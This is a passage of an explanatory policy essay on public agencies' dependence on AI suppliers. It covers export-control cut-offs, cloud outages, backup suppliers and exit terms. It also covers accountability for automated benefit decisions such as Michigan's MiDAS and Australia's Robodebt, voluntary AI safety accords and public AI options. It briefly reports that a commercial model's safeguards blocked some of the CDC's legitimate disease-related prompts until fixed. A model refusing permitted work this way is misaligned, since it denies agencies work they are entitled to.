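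Other agencies used versions over which Anthropic had more influence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which had safeguards designed for the general public. AI companies try to prevent misuse related to infectious disease, and for a time the safeguards interfered with the agency's work by blocking some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its own partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

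The government itself caused a cut-off on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order that afternoon and took both models offline the same day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It disabled them for all customers, not only foreign nationals, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Anthropic objected that the government had not specified its security concerns. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days.

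Most customers probably lost little. Fable had been on general sale for less than a week, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could go back to the ones they had used before. Mythos users may have lost more. Anthropic had offered an earlier version to selected organizations since April for finding and repairing security flaws, and few other models could do that work as well. No public account describes what these organizations used instead.

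A well-written contract would not have prevented this interruption, because a company must obey its government whatever it has promised its customers. A second American supplier would not necessarily help either, because the government could restrict that supplier's models in the same way.

### When several services fail together

On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world, including the messaging app Signal, several British banks and the website of the UK tax authority. Amazon explained that two copies of an automated program tried to update the internet address of one of its main databases at almost the same time. One copy deleted the other's update and left the address blank, so software could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon systems that relied on the database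 took about 15 hours in all to recover.

AI services from different companies can also fail at the same time. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. An office that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both. The fault began when a database change doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors, and Cloudflare's software could not handle the larger file.

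A backup AI service helps less if the same fault can stop both it and the main service. Suppose two AI services are each unavailable for 40 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 40 × 40 ÷ 8,760 hours, or 11 minutes a year. If 10 of each service's 40 hours come from faults at a cloud company that hosts both, an agency with both services will still have at least 10 hours a year without either.

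Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

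AI played an indirect part in at least one of these outages. Organizations were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can cause new faults. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs. Most of the systems that failed were ordinary networks and office software, so these events don't show that public bodies have become too dependent on AI companies. But a service that relies on AI also relies on those systems and will fail when they do.

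### Several suppliers

The Pentagon case is fairly good evidence for having several suppliers. OpenAI, Google and xAI were already under contract when the department needed to replace Claude, and starting with a company it had never vetted would have taken much longer. But a second supplier is only usable if it has passed security review, engineers have connected it to the agency's records, and some staff use it regularly.

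Whether a contract with a second supplier is worth the cost depends on how much time it saves. Suppose a benefits agency loses $100,000 for each day that its AI system is unavailable. It would need 90 days to find and approve a new supplier, but only 5 to move to one it already uses. If there is a 2 percent chance each year of losing the current supplier, the second contract saves an average of 0.02 × 85 × $100,000, or $170,000 a year. The contract is worth buying if it costs less than that, or if a long interruption would do harm that money cannot repair. A town library whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours probably does not need a second supplier.

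The agency also has to check which models each supplier's product uses and where they run, and it could require suppliers to disclose this. Disclosure costs little, though a supplier may resist it or want permission to change models without telling its customers. Choosing suppliers that use different data centers may cost more, because fewer companies will qualify.

### Open-weight models in reserve

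The department now also uses open-weight models, including Nemotron, from the chip company Nvidia. If an agency had its own copy of such a model, the copy would keep working through an order like the one in June. The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that having a copy matters more than whether the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic never published Claude's weights, but the department could keep using its copy for months after the two fell out.

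Keeping the chips ready is a large part of the cost. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, running an eight-chip machine all year costs about $210,000, not including the staff to maintain it. An agency could save most of this by renting chips only in an emergency. But after a major outage, thousands of other customers might want the same chips, and the rented chips might be in the data center that failed.

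The evidence that switching to open-weight models works is weaker than the evidence for having several suppliers. The experiments in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* suggest that modest local machines can run some public services. Sankar listed open-weight models among the Pentagon's replacements but did not say how much of the work they do. No public body has reported moving a large service to an open-weight model during an emergency.

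### Terms for leaving

A contract can require the supplier to return records in a format that other software can read, help with the move to a new supplier, and keep the old service running for a fixed period. It can also let the customer keep using a model for some time after the supplier withdraws it. The supplier will probably charge for these promises, and a small council may not have enough bargaining power to get them.

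The Pentagon's six-month phase-out shows the value of a transition period, though the government imposed it. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move, and the department needed more than six months. Civilian agencies had a few days, and some had to stop work.

Legislation can help customers who are too small to bargain. The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, requires cloud companies to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of up to 30 days. It also bans switching fees from January 2027. The law probably applies to many hosted AI services. It covers the supplier's part of the move, but the Pentagon spent most of its time on approvals and integration, which depend on the customer.

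### Practice in working without AI

An agency can also keep the ability to do the work by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. The power companies still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them, so they could send crews to the substations to close the switches by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

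A plan is less useful if nobody has practiced it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers across England's National Health Service, and hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. The UK's National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally, so it was not immediately clear who should lead the response.

Practicing work without AI mainly takes staff time. If each of a helpline's 40 clerks spends four of 220 working days a year answering calls without AI, the agency gives up about 2 percent of their time, or roughly $44,000 at $60,000 a clerk. The practice also preserves the skills the agency needs to check the AI's answers, and those skills would strengthen its position when it renegotiates the contract.

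The more labor AI saves, the less realistic it is to fall back on manual work. Sankar said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming ten eight-hour working days, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. No organization would keep that many people in reserve, so a plan for working manually has to specify which tasks will continue and which can wait. During the November grounding, the aviation agency kept passengers safe by stopping flights, which can work for a few hours but not for a month.

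### What to measure

Officials could settle much of the disagreement by recording and publishing how long each stage of a replacement takes. The Pentagon probably has the dates on which each of its systems received approval for a new model, finished its integration and stopped using Claude. If it published those dates and the cost, readers could see whether most of the seven months were spent on the department's own procedures, which it could shorten, or on technical work that any buyer would face. Secrecy prevents some of this, but civilian agencies changed models in the same year and could publish their own dates and costs.

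Agencies should also measure quality before and after changing AI provider. An agency could give the old and new systems the same past cases and have experts mark the answers without knowing which system produced them. If the old system was right 95 percent of the time, the agency would need about 430 cases for each system to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 90 percent. It would need many more to detect worse treatment of rare cases, because few of the 430 would be rare.

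An agency could test its backup arrangements with a drill. On an ordinary working day, it would stop using its main provider, switch to the backup, and count how many cases staff completed and how many they got wrong. It could then repeat the drill without any AI. The first drills should be short and take place when demand is low, because the disruption will affect people who need help that day. If a council could move its helpline to the backup in an afternoon with no more errors than usual, its main provider would have little power over it. If the drill failed, the council would find out while that provider was still available.

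## Who answers when a company performs a public function

A public body that changes AI providers still has to answer to the people its old system treated wrongly. Critics of private provision are partly right that, in the United States, these people lose their rights when a company does the work. They keep most of those rights as long as a public agency makes the final decision, although the rights are harder to use if the agency cannot explain its supplier's system. Most of them do not apply where no agency is involved.

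### One refusal, two routes

Suppose an unemployed cook applies for food stamps, the American program that helps poor households buy groceries. She qualifies, but the state confuses her with a salaried person of the same name and turns her down. In one case, a caseworker in a public office makes the mistake. In a second, a company's AI system reads her documents and recommends refusal, and a state employee approves the recommendation, because federal law has long reserved the decision for public employees. The table adds a third case, in which she applies to a grocery fund that a company runs on its own.

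| Step | Public office | Company's AI system, hired by the state | Company's own fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The state must give specific ones | Same duty, but the state may not know the reason | Whatever the company promises |
| Records | Her file, plus the agency's documents under public records law | Her file, but the company can keep much about the system secret | No public records law |
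| Appeal | Hearing before an impartial official | Same hearing | The company's complaints process |
| Court | She can sue under the Constitution | She can sue the state this way, but seldom the company | Ordinary contract, consumer and discrimination law |
| Vote | She can vote against the officials in charge | She can vote against the officials who hired the company | None |

The duty to give reasons comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which *Goldberg v. Kelly* applied to welfare. Indiana's automated benefits system led to a dispute over how specific those reasons must be. According to the ACLU, whose Indiana branch brought the case, applicants had to send in as many as 20 to 30 documents, and the state rejected people for failing to cooperate if even one was missing. The IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper, reported that the agency defended its letters by saying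 they included a code for the general problem, such as unverified income. The Indiana Supreme Court found the letters "insufficiently explanatory" (Case Clips' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012)), but it let the state refuse food stamps to people who had actually failed to cooperate.

Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to detect fraud between 2013 and 2015. Automation did not excuse the state from explaining its decisions, but the agency could not do so without knowing the reasons for them. When people challenged the system's accusations, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

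The cook can read her own file before a hearing. To find out whether the system has confused other people too, she or a journalist would need the agency's records, but the federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold a company's confidential business information. Many courts used to require proof that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked for the amount each grocery store took in from food stamps. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too, according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

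A company could use this rule to keep its error rates and design documents secret. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) notes that companies might also become more willing to give the government information, so officials could learn more even as the public lost access to it. An agency can limit the problem by refusing to promise secrecy or running its own tests, since the results would be its own records.

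States have their own records laws, many with similar exemptions. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes how the Detroit Free Press used Michigan's law to obtain documents in the MiDAS case, which showed that a fault in importing data had led the system to accuse people on incomplete information.

An appeal would probably solve the cook's problem. She has 90 days to ask for a hearing, and the state then normally has 60 days to hold it and decide. The hearing official doesn't have to understand the AI system to see that the salary belongs to someone else. But winning would correct only her case. In Michigan, the agency was still defending its system while 64 percent of the fraud claims were under review or overturned on appeal, according to Charette in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*.

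### When the Constitution binds a company

The cook can sue the state if the hearing goes against her. She would find it much harder to sue the company for violating her constitutional rights, because the Constitution mostly limits government.

The Supreme Court explained the exceptions in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public access channels, on which residents can broadcast their own programs. The nonprofit barred two producers after they made a film criticizing it, and they sued, claiming it had violated their right to free speech. The Court ruled against them 5–4.

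Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives three examples of when a private body counts as part of the state: when it performs a function that traditionally only government has performed, when the government forces it to take a particular action, and when the government acts jointly with it. A government contract, license or monopoly is not enough by itself, according to Justia's summary of the case. The four dissenting justices thought the nonprofit in the case had taken over the city's own responsibility and should have inherited the city's duties.

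Few services AI companies now offer would meet the first test, because private schools, forecasters and charities have existed for centuries. Running an election would meet it, but answering questions about one probably would not, so the chatbots that gave voters wrong information in October's test probably broke no constitutional rule.

The cook has a better argument than the producers did. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court held that the Constitution bound a private doctor whom a state had hired to treat prisoners, because the state owed prisoners medical care and had delegated that duty to him. A state also owes applicants a fair process, so the Constitution might also bind a company that writes the refusal letters. Michigan claimants made a similar argument when they sued agency staff and two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, for denying them due process (US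 District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*). The cook could also try ordinary claims such as negligence, but she usually could not enforce the state's contract with the company, because she did not sign it.

A person who is wrongly accused can also vote. Michigan's governor began replacing the leaders of the unemployment agency in 2021 after public outcry and pressure from legislators, according to Carr. But MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, well under 1 percent of the state's population, and so small a group rarely decides an election. Contracting out weakens the vote a little further because a new governor may still be bound by the previous governor's contract.

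### The same refusal in the European Union

Many of the European Union's rules apply to a decision whether a public agency or a private company makes it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities, or companies acting for them, use it to judge whether people qualify for public benefits. The agency must assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. Both the agency and private companies that provide public services must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. An applicant could demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

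She could not rely on most of these duties yet. The Act originally applied them from August 2, 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make many of their older systems comply.

EU data protection law already gives people some help. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, and people can usually insist that a human review them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the restriction to a German company that calculates credit scores, because lenders relied heavily on its scores. The restriction could also apply to a company whose recommendations officials routinely approve.

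The court also treats trade secrets differently than the US Supreme Court does. In a 2025 case about another credit check, it held that a company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming secrecy. The company has to show the protected information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. This helps people who want to understand why they were refused, but a journalist investigating a whole system would need a different law.

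### Policy set by purchasing

Reasons and appeals help a person after a mistake, but Goodwin and Salem are concerned with an earlier stage, when someone decides how the system will work. An American agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and explain its final choice. Goodwin and Salem argue that as AI takes on more decisions, policy will depend on how the agency sets up the software. The agency chooses that setup mainly when it buys the product, without telling the public or asking Congress.

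Suppose a state buys software to check 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. On one setting it catches 900 of the frauds but accuses 2,000 honest people. On a more cautious setting it catches 700 and accuses 300. The first setting catches 200 more frauds but makes 1,700 more false accusations. Choosing between them is a policy decision, but a purchasing officer and a salesperson could make it in a meeting, and nobody would have to publish it.

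Goodwin and Salem also expect career officials, who keep their jobs when the president changes, to lose influence. Political appointees can easily dominate purchasing, whereas writing rules depends on career staff. Earlier privatization replaced public employees with private ones, and Goodwin and Salem think AI will replace both. They recall that during the first Trump administration, a career official's disclosure drew attention to the administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine. In this year's Pentagon dispute, by contrast, they think a company's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, rather than a law or an official.

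Their description makes rulemaking sound somewhat more open than it is. Federal law exempts rules about benefits, grants and contracts from the requirement to take public comments. Many agencies took comments anyway, but the Department of Health and Human Services ended its policy of doing so in 2025. Agencies can therefore set benefits policy without public debate even when they don't use AI. Purchasing is partly open, since agencies advertise most large contracts and losing bidders can challenge the result, but that process protects the bidders and gives someone like the cook no say.

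Even those safeguards may not apply to some AI deals. Privacy International reports that officials at the UK's technology department call their work with AI suppliers "collaborations" rather than procurement, saying that they develop the tools further instead of using them as sold. If an arrangement is not a purchase, the rules on advertising contracts and comparing bids may not cover it.

Goodwin and Salem want Congress to set conditions on what agencies buy. A 2018 law already restricts federal purchases from certain Chinese companies, and three agencies wrote its detailed rules. Congress could set conditions on military AI purchases too, for example by requiring the Pentagon to certify that it doesn't use the systems it buys for mass surveillance.

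### What Indiana could enforce

The best reply to their argument, found in their own proposal, is that a contract can impose duties. A state could require a company to give a specific reason for every refusal, open its system to testing and pay a penalty for late decisions, which are stricter standards than most civil servants work under.

Indiana agreed to pay IBM $1.3 billion over ten years to modernize and automate the processing of applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Governor Mitch Daniels canceled the contract less than three years in, and the two sides sued each other in 2010. The first judge blamed both, saying "Neither party deserves to win this case," but he ruled that the state had not proved a serious enough breach by IBM and owed the company $52 million (Law360 (2012)).

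The Indiana Supreme Court disagreed (Case Clips' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016)). The contract set performance standards and defined how to judge a breach, and IBM had consistently missed some of the deadlines in those standards. The court held that paying the agreed penalties did not excuse these failures. The recession and a surge in applications did not excuse them either, because the contract already had ways to deal with both. Lower courts then set the damages at $128 million, less nearly $50 million that the state owed IBM in fees, and the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the result (Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019)).

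The state therefore held a large company to its promises, which it could hardly have done with one of its own departments. But this took nine years of litigation, and the damages went to the state, not to the people who had gone without benefits. Applicants won better letters by suing the state in a separate case. The court also held that the contract's general policy objectives bound IBM only where the contract had turned them into specific standards, so a duty that nobody had written down in measurable terms would have been hard to enforce.

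### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency spent about $44 million on MiDAS, software that private contractors helped to build. One aim was to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. The software followed fixed rules, such as treating a person's failure to return a questionnaire as fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

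Suspected fraud cases rose fivefold. Michigan fined people four times the amount it said they had wrongly received, and it could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. In just over a year, the agency's income from fraud cases and fines grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million, which gave it little reason to doubt the results. In 2014, Carmelita Colvin received a letter demanding more than $13,000, though she had been eligible for her benefits (Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*).

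The state later reviewed the accusations. Charette gives these results:

| Who decided | Cases | Share wrong | Approximate wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

An earlier review had found 93 percent of the software-only decisions wrong, but it covered only about 22,000 of them, according to the AI Incident Database. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate to 44 percent, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. That rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Charette also cites a system that the US Department of Veterans Affairs used to rate disabilities. It awarded more than human raters would have, yet staff overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings. Requiring an official to approve each decision may therefore protect people less than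 a hearing does.

The agency stopped using the software to decide fraud cases alone in September 2015. It apologized in 2017 but fought the claimants' lawsuit for compensation. An appeals court dismissed the case that July because the claimants had filed too late. They eventually won on appeal, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. By then some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Carr adds that the state hired the consulting company Deloitte to build the replacement.

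MiDAS is an imperfect example of the risks of private provision. Contractors helped build the system, but the agency chose to remove human review, ignored warnings and collected the fines, which it reportedly returned later. Public ownership of the software would not have changed those decisions.

### Robodebt

The Australian government itself created the Robodebt scheme. From 2016, its welfare department used an automated process to look for people it had overpaid. The process compared their benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office, then assumed that each person's income had been the same in every two-week period of the year.

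Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. The department would spread her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 two-week periods, so she would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks while claiming. It would then ask for money back unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Charette reported in 2018 that more than 20 percent of the letters were wrong or greatly overstated the debt.

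Australians had all the rights the cook would have at a public office. Some appealed, and from 2017 members of an independent tribunal ruled that average income could not prove a debt. The government continued the scheme for more than two years without challenging those rulings in court, where a defeat would have bound it in every case. It conceded only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

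The government agreed to repay the roughly A$750 million it had collected and to pay A$112 million in compensation. After a change of government, a royal commission with the power to compel testimony called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Career officials had not stopped the scheme, contrary to what Goodwin and Salem might hope, and some had helped to defend it.

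In both Michigan and Australia, people could win their own appeals without changing the system used to accuse them. Legislators could require an agency to suspend automated decisions once a set share of appeals succeeds. A 20 percent limit, for instance, would probably have stopped MiDAS much earlier. The rule would work equally well for a public office and a contractor, provided that someone publishes appeal results.

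### Oversight of the AI companies

The company that trained an AI model may be two contracts away from the person whose claim the model helps to decide. In the United States, its main federal safety commitments are voluntary. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

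Under the safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee these measures. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as telling the companies to police themselves.

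The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on December 3. The companies are to have an internal team, an auditor and a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised only to "aim" for a board review by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

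These audits would do little to protect the cook, because they cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that break into other systems. A model could pass every check and still confuse her with someone else. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, which supply models to many agencies through their own products, are not signatories.

Two weeks before the signing, a group of organizations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory, independent audits. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has also kept its method for testing new models secret. Agencies that buy the models and people affected by them therefore cannot see what the tests cover.

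*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills that members of Congress have proposed to replace voluntary commitments with law.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
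| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against others |

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Congress has been slow with other AI bills too. In mid-September, 11 had left committee and none had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

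The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to helping someone in the cook's position, because it would let people outside the contract hold the developer responsible. But a court would first have to decide whether a wrong recommendation counts as the model's own action when a state employee approved it.

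## Public AI services and utility-style rules

People whom a private AI service has misled or turned away would have more options if a public service offered the same help, or if the company owed its customers the duties that railroads and power companies owe theirs. Those who want government to set the terms for AI companies usually propose one or both of these remedies. Neither requires government to own part of the companies, which is what Thierer mainly opposes.

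### A floor that private rivals must beat

In *The Public Option* (2019), the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott describe public options, which are services that government guarantees to everyone at a controlled price while private companies sell alternatives. The US Postal Service delivers parcels alongside FedEx and UPS, and public libraries lend books that people could also buy. Some public options provide a minimum that people can add to, as Americans add private savings to Social Security. Others, such as public universities, compete with private providers for users.

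A public option can protect people who never use it. Suppose a city offers students tutoring for $7 a month, and students think a company's tutoring is worth $2 a month more. The company can charge them up to $9, because above that price the city's tutoring would be the better deal. If the company's tutoring became worse than the city's, it would have to charge less than $7. This works even if officials don't know the company's costs, which they would need to know to set a price limit.

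The protection disappears if the public service has no room for people who want to return. In the earlier example, a city closed a $7 program because a company charged $5, and three years later the company asked for $11. Suppose the city instead keeps a small program for 10,000 of its 100,000 students and buys the company's service for the rest. If the program has fixed costs of $100,000 a month and each student adds $6, the city pays a total of $610,000 a month, compared with $500,000 if it had closed the program. Over the three years at the $5 price, it spends about $4 million more.

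When the company asks for $11, the city can take all its students back at $7 each, saving $14.4 million over the next three years. Keeping the small program is therefore worth the money if the chance of such a price increase exceeds about 28 percent. This assumes the city could expand the program tenfold without delay, which is more realistic for tutoring software than for human tutors.

### Four ways to build public AI

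Governments have begun to build public AI in different ways. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) examined programs from Canada to the United Arab Emirates and sorted them into four approaches. They counted government work on chips, cloud computing, models or applications as public AI, but not regulation or open-source projects without government backing.

| Approach | Who does the work | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
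|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Companies under contract | India's access to more than 18,000 AI chips | Speed | Can strengthen dominant companies and leave officials with little expertise |
| Networked collaboration | Universities and nonprofits with public funding | Empire AI, a computing center for New York researchers | Supports research that would not make a profit | Needs long-term funding and covers few everyday uses |
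| State-corporate fusion | Companies that the state or its rulers partly own | China and the United Arab Emirates | Government can direct development | Hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public option | Government itself | Japan's ABCI computing system, open to researchers and companies | Adds a competitor and builds public expertise | Needs sustained spending and skilled staff |

India's program shows how outsourcing can let suppliers demand better terms once a government depends on them. Ten companies own the chips and promised discounted rates for the first 36 months, after which the government will have to renegotiate. The program also buys first from the lowest bidders, which led to complaints that these bidders would supply outdated chips.

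The British designers of Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge, tried to avoid depending on a single chip supplier. Nvidia dominates the market, and software written for its programming platform is hard to move to other chips. The designers chose Intel, whose programming tools also work with other companies' chips. Sitaraman and Parek note that nobody yet knows whether this choice will make Dawn less competitive.

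Outsourcing does not always reduce a government's knowledge of AI, though Sitaraman and Parek think it "invariably" will. The US National Hurricane Center uses Google's model, but it still employs forecasters who compare the model with others and publish its errors. Sitaraman and Parek make a stronger case that outsourcing is faster, since a government can buy access to a model in weeks but needs years to build a computing center. They were writing in early 2025, when most of these programs were too new to judge by results.

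### The case for public models

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want government to go further and build its own AI models. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), they argued that companies should not alone decide how such an important technology works. A company chooses what its model learns from and which requests it refuses, and customers see only the results, whereas a public agency would have to make those choices in the open.

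In a 2024 article with Norman Eisen, a former US ambassador, they gave examples of questions the public could then help decide: whether a model may learn from copyrighted works, who should get access when computing power is short, and which sensitive uses, such as policing, should need a license. They expected private models to continue and thought companies of any size could build products on the public one.

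The argument for public AI is strongest where a public body needs something that a company has little reason to provide. When Claude's safeguards blocked some of the disease-control agency's prompts, the agency had to ask Anthropic for a fix. With a public model, it could have set suitable limits itself. An open-weight model would also allow this, but the developer would still have chosen the training data.

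Even in an open process, few citizens would read a proposal about training data, and the companies and campaign groups that did would have interests of their own. Elected officials could also use their control of a model to shape what it tells people.

### Equal treatment and separate businesses

Sitaraman and Alex Pascal proposed "public utility-style regulation" for AI companies in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and on AI infrastructure for industry, disputed their paper point by point in *A critique of the call for public AI*.

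An equal-treatment rule would require a provider to offer customers in the same position the same service on the same terms. Lockwood asked whether that would mean "GSA prices for everyone", referring to the prices that the US government's purchasing agency negotiates. It probably wouldn't, because a company that had to offer every town ChatGPT for $1 would more likely withdraw the $1 offer to federal agencies. The rule would stop providers from charging small buyers more than large ones, but large buyers would lose some of their discounts.

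Equal treatment matters most between a cloud company and the AI developers that rent its computers. Suppose a cloud company charges developers $3 for the computing needed to answer a thousand questions, and sells answers from its own AI model for the same price. A rival that rents from the company and matches that price has nothing left to pay for training. A regulator could make the company charge its own AI division the same $3, but this would only move money within the company. The regulator would also have to check that the company's retail price covered all of its AI division's costs.

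Separating cloud companies from businesses that compete with their customers would remove a motive to overcharge those customers. Sitaraman and Pascal compared cloud companies to railroads that owned coal mines and could overcharge competing mines for transport. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Lockwood replied that coal and railroads are each useful without the other, while a data center is useless without chips and a chip is useless without a model to run. A company that designs all three together may also work more efficiently.

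Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells a competing model, so it has a conflict of interest. But Anthropic also rents from Amazon, and the price cuts of 2026 do not suggest that cloud companies have driven developers out of the market. A government could start by requiring cloud companies to treat all developers equally, and require them to separate their cloud and model businesses only if that fails.

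### Price limits and a duty to keep serving

Price limits suit AI less well than they suit water. If the price of an ordinary model falls fivefold every year, a limit set at today's price would be more than 3,000 times the market price after five years. England's water regulator reviews its limits about every five years, and it struggled even though pipes change slowly.

A more useful rule would require a company to renew contracts at the price it offers new customers. In the earlier hold-up example, a provider could charge a public body $13 million a year for a service worth $10 million elsewhere, because moving was expensive. Under this rule, the provider could not charge the public body more than it charged new customers. It might respond by offering smaller introductory discounts, so the public body would pay more at first.

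Utilities also have a duty to keep serving. In the United States, a railroad needs a federal regulator's approval to abandon a line, and an interstate gas company needs it to stop a service. An AI company with a similar duty might have to keep an old model available to public bodies for a year after replacing it. It could also deposit a copy with an independent custodian, who would release it to customers if the company went bankrupt. The deposit would partly make up for AI companies having no equivalent of the special administration that keeps a failed water company running.

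Both measures have drawbacks. Keeping an old model running takes up chips that could run a better one, and a stored copy of a powerful model would attract thieves. The company would also need the right to cut off dangerous users, though the law could require it to give reasons and allow an appeal. The duty also could not override an order from the company's own government, such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

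Lockwood's broader objection is that a power company has to stay near its customers, while an AI company can move to a country without such rules. A government can avoid this by applying its rules to any company that sells to customers in its territory. The EU's Data Act does this for cloud companies, wherever their computers are. This works for a market of 450 million people, but a company might stop selling in a small country that tried it alone.

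### Governed dependence

Small countries can't afford to compete in building the best models, either. South Korea's science ministry proposed spending 5.6 trillion won in 2027 on leading models and related technology, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is about $4 billion at an assumed 1,400 won to the dollar, or roughly a fifth of Estonia's annual state budget.

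İbrahimov proposed "governed dependence" for countries in this position, meaning that they import AI on carefully chosen terms. A ministry could ask for a copy of the system that runs inside the country, test each update before accepting it, and keep the right to end the contract and take its records. Estonia's agreement to use ChatGPT in schools would come close to this if officials could test the tutor themselves and change supplier without disrupting lessons.

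Good terms reduce the harm from dependence without ending it. The Pentagon had its own copy of Claude, but few small states could get a company to hand over its best model, and any copy they got would fall behind within a year. Small states could negotiate better terms by buying together. They could also run everyday services on open-weight models and use foreign companies' models only for the hardest tasks, so that a dispute with a company would interrupt fewer services.

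### South Korea's free service

South Korea plans to launch a public AI option, AI for All, on December 15, 2026. It will offer the country's 51 million residents a general chatbot and help with government services. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao developed it, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). SK Telecom and KT are telephone companies, and Kakao runs a messaging app with 49 million users.

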